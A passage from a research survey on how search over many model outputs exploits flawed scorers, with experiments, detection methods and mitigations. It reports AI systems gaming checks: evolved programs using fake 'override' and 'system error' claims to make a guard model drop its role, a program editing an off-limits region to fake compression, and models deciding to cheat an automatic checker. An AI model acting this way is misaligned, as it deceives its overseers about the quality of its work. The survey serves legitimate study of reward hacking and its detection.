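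The probability of returning an unsafe answer provably approaches 100% whenever the ranking scores of accepted unsafe answers have a sufficiently heavier upper tail than those of accepted safe ones. This can happen even when both scorers have tiny average errors. A similar comparison of upper tails determines whether ordinary best-of-n selects right or wrong answers.

To test the idea on a language model, they sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model ranked those it accepted. A separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark stood in for true safety. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe and, for n = 256, breaks that share down by how the unsafe answers were selected.

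| Reward model | Unsafe at n = 1 | Unsafe at n = 256 | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outranked a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

A larger search makes it more likely that at least one safe answer passes the filter, but it also gives the ranking step more unsafe answers to overrate. The second effect was larger with the Beaver reward model, while with Skywork larger searches gave safer outputs overall. Both models ranked the same responses after the same filtering, so the difference must come from the ranking.

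This comparison is strong evidence that a developer can't judge whether more search is safe from a safety filter's accuracy alone. The percentages are less certain, because the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and a reward model could give high scores to answers that the classifier wrongly labels unsafe. The Skywork result also covers only 256 candidates.

### Choosing a robot's next action

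The robot experiments described earlier also used two scores. Khattar and colleagues weighted the simulator's predictions of safety and progress equally instead of filtering out unsafe actions.

The robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The simulator may predict a safety violation that the progress score outweighs, which could happen even with a perfect simulator, or it may fail to predict the violation. A safety filter based on the same predictions would prevent only the first kind of violation. With more candidates, undetected violations rose from 17 to 50 chosen actions when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly, with 400 attempts at each budget.

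In one task, which involved placing a frying pan, the predicted score rose while the quality of the chosen actions fell. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, but their score in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task safely with the flawed simulator, but did so every time with the accurate one. Khattar and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, and it is based on ten attempts at each budget.

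Repeated decisions also make the results harder to interpret. When the comparison was repeated with more attempts, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human hands fell again, from 77% to 64%. But the average *predicted* score fell too, even though drawing more candidates in a fixed situation can't lower the expected score of the best one. Different actions probably led the robot into situations where the available actions scored lower. A decline over a whole task can therefore combine bad choices in familiar situations with the effects of reaching worse situations.

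Robotics papers also report larger failures with learned scores. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with a reward learned from human preferences reduced the true return by up to 76%.

### Searches that revise their best candidates

In an evolutionary program search, a language model edits existing programs and a scorer runs the results. High-scoring programs become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several.

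A search that builds on its highest-scoring outputs can reach outputs that best-of-n would almost never find. Suppose a program can fool the scorer only if it contains three unusual features, and the base model adds each one in 1% of attempts. An independent sample contains all three with probability one in a million, so a search over 300 samples finds such a program 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that each feature raises the score on its own, and the search runs three rounds of 100 attempts, starting each round from the highest-scoring program so far. Each round finds the next feature with probability 63%, so the search finds all three about 25% of the time with the same number of samples.

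Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, which is 300 here, while the three rounds multiply it by about 250,000. The advantage disappears if the features raise the score only in combination, because the search then does not select for the first one. The same arithmetic applies to real improvements, which is why people use these searches. Feedback favours whichever route to a higher score has the easiest steps, whether or not it leads to better programs.

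An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows such a climb. They gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always lies, one who always tells the truth and one who is truthful only about a particular door. A program had to question the guards and then open the door with the $110 prize. The search quickly found questions that guarantee the prize in theory, but the cheap language model playing the guards often answered wrongly. Later programs reworded the questions and eventually tried to make the model abandon its role.

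| Approach in the question | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct question | $83 |
| Same question, reworded | $93–94 |
| Request for an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires truthful answers | $103 |
| Claim that an override has suspended the guard's role | $110 |

Each change raised the score a little, which made the search more likely to build on it. The final program won every time by breaking the rules of the puzzle. Georgiev and colleagues describe the puzzle as somewhat artificial, but they also saw programs exploit flawed scorers in their mathematical work, for instance when a scorer checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold.

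Without doing anything that looks like cheating, a search can also find solutions that work reliably only on the kinds of cases the scorer tests. In a problem about covering a square grid with tiles, the prompt asked for a method that works at every grid size, but the scorer tested only perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square but unreliable at other sizes.

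### How a false score can displace a real discovery

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) document a failure in detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model reading a long prompt stores intermediate results for every token, which takes a lot of memory. The researchers searched for programs that decide which results to discard, and scored each program by the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tasks after the program had supposedly discarded 83% of the results.

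The scorer didn't check that the program had discarded anything. In two of four runs, the search produced a program that kept everything and scored 95.6, the same as a model with no compression. Poudel and colleagues corrected the two programs, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0. These later tests required discarding 88% of the stored results, so a small part of the drop may come from the harder setting.

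A longer run lost a real discovery because of the same flaw. After 1,073 rounds, its best program discarded the required amount and scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the best program from the earlier, more closely guided searches. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything had scored 95.6 and replaced it. A program that discarded the required amount was unlikely to regain first place, because discarding information rarely improves accuracy. The edit responsible was in a part of the file that a comment marked as off limits, but the software didn't enforce the restriction.

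This case is better evidence of displacement than of a gradual climb. The exploit needed only one small edit, which independent sampling could also have produced, and it arose in a different line of programs from the real discovery. The evidence also comes from a single run, because the other two that Poudel and colleagues started at this length stalled.

When a search builds new candidates from earlier ones, a scorer's error can affect more than the final choice. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can dominate the selection of starting points, so that later programs inherit the exploit. In best-of-n, an overrated candidate can win but does not affect the other candidates.

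### How common are these exploits?

No study in this area gives a reliable overall rate of reward hacking, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes it as a frequent failure pattern. It remained common even though a critique agent had checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. One user described a program that created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

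Stronger base models may find exploits deliberately (the adversarial form of Goodhart's law) instead of through a series of lucky edits. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that cheating was common when GPT-6 Astra and internal OpenAI models worked on combinatorics problems with an automatic checker. At least 4 of the 21 solutions the internal models proposed relied on it. The models' written reasoning often showed them deciding that a problem was too hard and then trying to game the checker. They understood the task, since the instructions explained what counted as cheating and frontier models could reliably recognise it when acting as judges.

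The extra exposure to scorer errors doesn't always bring better results. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalysed logged runs and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text.

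## How can one detect that the score and the aim have come apart?

Detecting when true quality stops improving requires information beyond the search's scores, because a larger batch has a higher top score whether or not its winner is any better. Trusted quality labels are the most reliable source, and a few hundred are often enough to find a large problem. Methods that don't use labels depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the scores.

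### Labelling the winners

The most direct test is to plot true quality against n on held-out prompts, which nobody used to build or tune the system. If the task has an answer key, one can label a large pool of candidates for each prompt and calculate the whole curve, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Khalaf and colleagues plotted such curves for reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 examples. Corrupting a quarter of the training labels made the declines in true quality more pronounced, but declines also occurred with clean labels, so the test is still needed when the training data is clean.

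When people have to judge quality, labeling is the main constraint, and labels are most useful on the candidates that the search would return. To test best-of-256 on 400 prompts, the base model must write 102,400 candidates, but people need to judge only the 400 that the search selects. If half of those are right, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points from a known success rate would be two standard errors. The standard error is smaller for other success rates, for example 1.5 points at 90%.

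This is close to the minimum. A true drop of 5 points would show up as two standard errors or more only about half the time, and a drop of 7 points almost 80% of the time. If the success rate at the smaller budget also comes from 400 separate labels, the standard error of the difference rises to 3.5 points. Testing both budgets on the same prompts usually reduces this error, because a hard prompt lowers both success rates.

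The 400 labels also need to be independent. Labelling the top four candidates for each of 100 prompts gives 400 labels, but answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, these labels give about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the standard error is 4 points.

Labels on randomly chosen candidates are mostly wasted when testing whether the score and the aim have diverged. By the quantile identity, a candidate at score quantile u has weight n·u^(n−1) in the quality of best-of-n, and this weight is close to zero for most candidates when n is large. A random label is therefore worth roughly (2n − 1)/n² of a label on a best-of-n winner.

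| Budget n | Labelled winners that 400 random labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 4 | 175 |
| 16 | 48 |
| 64 | 12 |
| 256 | 3 |

Random labels are still useful for measuring the base model's average quality, which shows whether the search beats a random pick.

### Auditing the top ranks

Gui and colleagues propose a statistic that compares the top-scoring candidates with the rest. It is the average true quality of candidates above some score quantile τ, minus the average over all candidates:

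T(τ) = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ from τ to 1 of Q(u) du − (average quality).

A negative value means that the candidates the scorer rates highest are worse than random picks. The statistic uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

The audit's result depends heavily on the choice of τ. In the earlier invented example with Q(u) = u − 0.8u^20, the top eighth of candidates is 0.19 better than average, but the top 1% is 0.19 worse. The scorer would pass an audit of the top eighth, even though a search over 100 candidates does worse than a random pick. For a planned search over n candidates, it is sensible to audit roughly the top 1/n. Even then, a positive value shows only that these candidates are better than average, and a smaller search might do better.

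An audit can also be used to cap the budget, but the budget with the highest measured accuracy is subject to the winner's curse. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts for each task and reward model in their survey into two halves. On one half, they compared the top four of 32 responses with the average. If the top four were worse, they capped the budget at the value between 1 and 32 with the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept the budget at 32. On the other half, they measured the gain from the cap. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

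This gave 130 tests for the 65 pairs of task and reward model. In nine tests, the budget that looked best on one half clearly improved accuracy on the other. The statistic separated these nine from the rest with an AUC (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.983. Ordinary rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, which was not significantly different.

For the six pairs with a negative statistic, capping the budget raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant for four. Such failures were rare, so the average gain across all 65 pairs was 0.85 points. The survey provided little evidence that the statistic is more useful than rank accuracy, because all six scorers also ranked programs poorly overall. A stronger reason to audit the top ranks is that a scorer can rank well overall and fail only at the top. Gui and colleagues produced such scorers in simulations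 but did not find any in the survey.

Their experiment with the Tulu-3 reward model on MATH, described earlier, is an example of the audit in which the answers stay the same and only the reward model's input changes.

| Input to Tulu-3 | Rank accuracy | Top 1% compared with average (points) | Peak budget | Accuracy lost by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
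| Answer only | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Question hidden | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6-point loss is statistically supported, and it occurs in the only row where the top 1% did worse than average. That row also had the lowest rank accuracy, but low rank accuracy is a less specific warning. On GSM8K, Tulu-3 had an even lower rank accuracy of 0.569 when it was given only the answers, yet accuracy showed no statistically supported decline.

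None of these tests covers budgets beyond the size of the pool, for the reasons given earlier about extrapolation.

### What the scores alone can reveal

Suppose the scores for one prompt form a high group and a low group. The high group could contain the right answers or the wrong ones, and the scores could be the same in both cases. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so a method without labels has to assume which group is right.

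Yano and colleagues assume that the high group is right. Their stopping rule works on one prompt at a time and starts once the search has 32 candidates:

1. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. Treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
2. If the wrong answers have the wider spread, estimate the budget n* at which their best score catches up, using the formula given earlier.
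3. Stop if the search has already reached n*, and return the highest-scoring candidate so far. Otherwise continue.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for a planned budget of 8,192. "Declining problems" are those where the full search showed reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, full search | All problems, with stopping | Declining problems, full search | Declining problems, with stopping | Compute saved |
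|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

The rule is better at saving compute than at preventing overoptimisation. It saved a fifth to a third of the compute with almost no loss of average accuracy. On the declining problems, though, it recovered only 29–44% of the accuracy lost between n = 32 and n = 8,192. Stopping at 32 on all of those problems would have worked much better, but a user can't know in advance which problems they are.

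In 11.1% of the problem cases that Yano and colleagues examined, wrong answers had the higher average score, contrary to the rule's assumption about the high group. In most of these cases, wrong answers also had the wider spread. The rule then wrongly classifies them as right answers with a wide spread and lets the search continue, although accuracy is falling. In 1.4% of all cases, right answers had the lower average score but the wider spread, so the rule could stop a search whose accuracy would have recovered.

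Requiring a gap of at least 1.0 between the two means reduces the second kind of error to 0.4% of cases. But that threshold depends on the scale of the scores. On GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B, the average gap between right and wrong answers was about 1.3 for one reward model and 5.3 for another, so each reward model would need its own threshold.

The two fitted groups also may not correspond to right and wrong answers. They could be short and long answers, or answers reached by two different methods. A mixture fit will return two groups even if every answer is wrong. The overall spread of the scores can also be a poor guide to their upper tail.

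### A second scorer and unfamiliar outputs

A developer can also score the winners with a second scorer that played no part in selecting them. If its errors average zero at every level of quality and are independent of the first scorer's errors, its average score over the winners tracks their true quality. The developer could plot this average against n and look for where it stops rising while the first scorer's average keeps rising.

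The check fails when the scorers share a bias. Suppose that going from 10 candidates to 1,000 lowers the winners' true quality by 0.5 but also makes the winners more flattering, and that both scorers add 1 point for the extra flattery. The second scorer's average then rises by 0.5. Shared errors are common in practice, as they were among Iyengar's judges of mathematics answers. Agreement between scorers is therefore weak evidence of quality, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

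High agreement between judges has the same limitation. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had a Claude model and a GPT model judge whether each of 1,258 agent runs involved reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). This shows that the two judges applied a similar standard, but that standard could still be wrong.

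Another warning sign is an output unlike those the scorer learned from, since the scorer may be least reliable on such outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning system for seeking out unfamiliar situations, but treats unfamiliarity as a reason for caution. This approach needs only one reward model, whereas comparing several requires training and running them all.

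A check for unusual outputs assumes that the damaging errors are on such outputs. That fits extremal Goodhart, but not the programming failures in the survey by Gui and colleagues, where the overrated programs looked polished. Even in the answer-only failure on MATH, the top 1% of answers differed only slightly from the rest. They were about 3% shorter, and the share with a marked final answer was 2.6 percentage points lower. The check would have found little in either case. It can also wrongly flag correct solutions that are original, because they are unusual too.

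### Do reward-model benchmarks predict failure under search?

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better of a few responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n at any budget. Nearly perfect accuracy does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the scorer ruins a large search because its top 0.1% of candidates are all wrong. If half of all candidates are wrong and the scorer makes no other mistakes, it still correctly ranks 99.8% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong candidate.

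Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of a search. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama-3 model, corrupting a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the gain in gold reward from selecting by the proxy with the gain from selecting by the gold model.

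The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n, but proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. With one gold model, gold scores hardly fell as the search grew, while with another they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

This is evidence against independent normal noise as a full explanation. If that were the only source of error, accuracy would determine the shrinkage factor λ. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it has a simple form:

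accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√λ)/π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to λ = 0.5, and 90% to λ = 0.9. Two scorers with the same accuracy would then give the same true quality at every budget, and quality would never fall.

Some ways of measuring accuracy predicted search results better than others. Accuracy on mathematics comparisons had a correlation of 0.61 with search results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code comparisons. With a fixed number of labelled responses, labelling more responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.17. This low correlation makes sense because rescaling the scores can change the calibration error without changing which candidate wins.

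Wen and colleagues found that, for best-of-n, the most informative comparisons paired a preferred response of middling quality with a worse one, rather than two of the best responses. This need not conflict with auditing the top ranks, because they ranked responses by gold score, while the audit ranks them by the scorer being tested. A bad response that the scorer overrates can rank high in the audit but low by gold score, so these comparisons can detect it.

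*RewardBench 2* reports a stronger relation. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-n performance on seven sets of tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-n results on code and mathematics. These results are good reasons to use such benchmarks when choosing between reward models for a small search.

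They are much weaker evidence about whether a larger search is safe. The *RewardBench 2* experiment used 16 candidates per prompt. With 16 candidates, only 15% of winners come from the top 1% of candidates, compared with 92% when there are 256. A correlation measured at one number of candidates can't show whether accuracy is still rising or has begun to fall. The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than among the few best models a developer would consider.

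Benchmarks can also lose their value as developers raise their models' scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after training against those models. That finding concerns training, and *RewardBench 2* found benchmark scores less informative for training than for best-of-n.

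### Detectors that read the output or its reasoning

Some detectors look for signs of cheating in the output or in the steps that led to it. They can find a program that edits its own tests, but they aren't designed to find a wrong answer that was reached without cheating and that the scorer overrates.

One way to detect gaming in programs is to run tests that the search never used. A program that games the visible tests should fail these. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, human reviewers of flagged solutions found almost no cheating that passed every held-out test on a clearly specified problem. They also found cheating attempts that failed even the visible tests. A search that returns only passing programs would discard those attempts, but they still show the base model's tendency to cheat.

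Language models can also detect reward hacking without special training. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six inexpensive models 5,021 examples from six public datasets and asked for the probability that each was reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUC, 0.962, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost the same AUC and wrongly flagged 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

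The detectors were worse at judging agents that use tools over many steps. For the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7–15.9 percentage points lower on two datasets of such agents, and the share of hacks caught was 25–28 points lower. The datasets also differ in other ways, so tool use may not be the only cause.

When cheating is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is only 2.2%. In the study of turn-level best-of-n described earlier, a judge labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking. If those labels were right, a detector that caught all 17 and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest would also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

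A transcript sometimes doesn't contain enough information to tell whether a model exploited its scorer. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a median AUC of 0.911 for a detector on several reward-hacking benchmarks. One of these benchmarks tests whether the detector can tell that a model changed its answer because of an automatic grader. When the model's first answer already matches the one the grader rewards, the transcript doesn't show what the model would have answered without the grader. The detector caught every case on this benchmark, but 23% of its flags were wrong.

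The final output may also hide how an agent produced it. In *BAITBENCH*, both judges labelled 681 runs as reward hacking, but at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the agent's submission in only 409 of them. A much simpler signal was the number of experiments the agent marked to keep. Agents that hacked tended to keep more of the changes that raised the visible score, and this count alone gave an AUC of 0.76 when comparing runs under matched conditions.

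Written reasoning can help a detector, but it may not reveal the real source of an answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of its reasoning a model needs to get the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, forced the model to answer at each one, and recorded the average reward. A model that has found a shortcut can often get the reward after little reasoning. The test therefore flags a response if the area under its curve of reward against reasoning length exceeds the average for the model before training.

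To test the method, they trained small models on tasks with planted loopholes, such as a mathematics problem whose ID number was the correct answer. They scored the method by F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the method reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics and about 0.6 on code. A much larger language model that read the full reasoning reached about 0.7 on mathematics and less than 0.1 on code.

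The test assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than solving the task. It can wrongly flag an easy problem that the model solves at once and then discusses at length, and it works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. If the original model already cheats, the threshold will be too high. The test also takes a lot of compute in a large search, since each mathematics response needs five new answers at every cut-off point, but testing only the winning responses would take far less.

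Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a 14-million-parameter model to detect reward hacks in records of agents doing command-line tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, it caught 83% of hacks. On a subset that allowed direct comparison with a GPT-5.4 judge, the model caught 91% of hacks and the judge caught 71%, at the same false-positive rate. They estimate that the model costs about 10,000 times less per record than the judge.

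The small detector relies heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions.

| What the detector reads | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.947 | 83% |
| Record with reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| Record with reasoning removed, after training on such records | 0.763 | 23% |

After another language model reworded the reasoning but not the commands in 30 records of detected hacks, seven escaped detection. In a separate test on an artificial sequence, changing one token raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 88%. The measured error rates could therefore be unreliable for an agent that explains its actions differently, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

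### When the detector becomes part of the scorer

If a search discards every candidate that a detector flags, the detector becomes part of the scorer. The search then selects for candidates that score well and that the detector misses. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit the scorer and always outscore the others, and a detector catches 83% of them. The search will still select an exploiting candidate whenever it generates one of the 17% that the detector misses.

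| Budget n | Returns an exploit without the detector | Returns an exploit with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 82% |

The detector allows a search about six times as large for the same risk, but doesn't remove the risk. Its error rate on ordinary candidates is also a poor guide to its error rate on the winners, because any exploit that wins has escaped detection. Similarly, Wang and colleagues expect that training models with a penalty for failing their reasoning-effort test would teach them to cheat in ways the test misses.

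A detector that monitors the returned outputs without affecting which candidate is chosen avoids this selection effect. But if a developer tries many scorers and budgets and keeps the combination with the fewest flags, the detector is again part of the selection. Checking the chosen system then requires another detector, or new quality labels on prompts not used in the choice.

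## How can the search be made to withstand the scorer's errors?

A developer can respond to scorer errors by selecting less aggressively from the same ranking or by changing the ranking. Less aggressive selection makes an overrated answer less likely to be chosen but leaves it at the top of the ranking. Penalties for unusual outputs and additional scorers can move the answer down if they are sensitive to its flaw.

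### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n samples n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. At λ = 5, three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 have probabilities of 6%, 25% and 69%.

A fixed λ limits how hard even a very large batch can select. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence is at most

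log(n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λ))).

This approaches λ as n grows, while the KL divergence of best-of-n keeps growing with log n. They find that softer selection helps most when the scorer is poor.

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. When scores are quantiles, it achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence, with a divergence at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average score.

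Their HedgeTune algorithm sets the strength of any of these methods. For best-of-n it solves

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is the calibration curve. The equation holds when true quality and log u are uncorrelated among the winners. A slightly larger n would favour winners with higher quantiles, and at this point they are no better than the others. For the earlier invented curve Q(u) = u − 0.8u^20, the solution is n = 5.33, which rounds to the peak budget of 5. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that true quality and score quantile are uncorrelated, on average, within a batch weighted by the selection probabilities.

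HedgeTune needs true-quality labels only once, for a sample of scored outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger, more expensive judge could supply them. If quality has several turning points, as in some earlier examples, HedgeTune's solution could be at a lower peak or even a trough.

To test the method, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and set true quality equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring summaries, where quality fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. With trained reward models, the best λ recovered the peak quality. When scores conflicted with quality from the start, the best λ was 0, which means not searching.

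The 10% gain is over best-of-n with the same number of candidates. Best-of-Poisson can't beat best-of-n at its peak budget, because its expected quality is an average of best-of-n's expected quality over several budgets, and an average can't exceed the highest value. The same limit applies to soft best-of-n on score quantiles when the batch is large. Its output then has density proportional to e^(λu), where u is the score quantile. Expanding this in powers of u shows that the method is exactly best-of-n with n drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, redrawn whenever it is zero. For the invented curve, the best λ gives a quality of 0.66, while best-of-5 gives 0.67 with far fewer candidates.

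Softer selection is therefore mainly useful when the batch is already large or when changing the number of candidates, n, gives too coarse an adjustment. In the survey by Gui and colleagues, an audit-based budget cap was competitive with soft best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of soft selection on a simulated robot with 75 candidates per decision. No single strength was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every kind of simulator error, and they call the benefit modest.

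### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to limit how much a search can raise the probability of any one output. The user sets a parameter β, with smaller values giving more aggressive selection. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample n candidates and find a cut-off c at which max(0, score − c)/β averages 1 over the batch. This normalises the weights.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, score − c)/β, so that candidates below the cut-off get zero.
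3. Go through n new candidates in order and accept each with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of a candidate with the highest possible score. Return the first one accepted. If the procedure accepts none, it returns one further sample.

Suppose the first batch scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible score is 1, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and M is 5. In the second batch, a candidate scoring 0.6 has a 20% chance of acceptance, one scoring 0.8 has a 60% chance, and one scoring 1 is always accepted.

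The procedure multiplies each output's probability by roughly that output's weight, so here no output becomes more than about five times as likely as under the base model. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one output in 440. Best-of-440 draws at least one such output 63% of the time, but this procedure returns one only about 1% of the time. Sampling more candidates brings the results closer to the intended distribution without raising the fivefold limit.

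The guarantee uses the coverage coefficient C and the root mean squared scorer error ε from the earlier bound on best-of-n. Once n is large enough, the expected loss compared with the better policy is at most a constant times

ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from selecting too weakly, and the third is the loss from trusting the scorer too much. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three equal. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times ε√C when C is large enough. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constants set to 1, the upper bound on the loss is 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n at its best budget. Achieving this takes about 3,300 candidates instead of 440.

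The guarantee sets a floor under quality, but quality that starts above the floor can still fall towards it as n grows. In practice, users also have to tune β, because they rarely know C or ε and both vary between prompts.

The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sample, in per cent, for the Phi-3-Mini base model. The first figure in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second for best-of-n with 8,192 candidates.

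| Task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The clearest benefit is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer, where InferenceTimePessimism prevented a loss but gained almost nothing over a single sample. Many of the other differences are within the error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, which used the best β for each setting, while best-of-n used a fixed and probably excessive budget. Huang and colleagues suspect that the method adds little when answers are simply right or wrong, because in their theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal there.

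Unlike Best-of-Poisson, this procedure can beat best-of-n even at best-of-n's peak budget. On the invented curve, its best setting gives a quality of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for best-of-5. Picking at random from the top 27% of candidates gives 0.72. No rule that gives higher-scoring candidates at least as much weight as lower-scoring ones can do better on this curve, because every such rule is a mixture of random picks from different top fractions. Finding the right fraction requires labels and an estimate of the average quality above each cut-off, which the audit statistic from Gui and colleagues provides.

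### Penalising unusual outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score and then runs best-of-n as usual. The method measures unfamiliarity with a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features for typical outputs of the base model. The network predicts these features badly for unusual outputs, and its squared error is the penalty. Training requires prompts but no quality labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

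The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with OASST as the scorer. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two tasks in the table test it on unfamiliar prompts. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
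| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks and also raised the peak, which changing the search budget can't do. But on the two harder tasks, choosing the most familiar answer worked best, and using the reward model's scores made the results worse. The penalty's gains on those tasks therefore came from avoiding odd answers, not from making better use of the scores.

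Part of the effect may come from formatting. The prompt required the final answer to follow a particular marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might achieve some of the same improvement with almost no extra computation.

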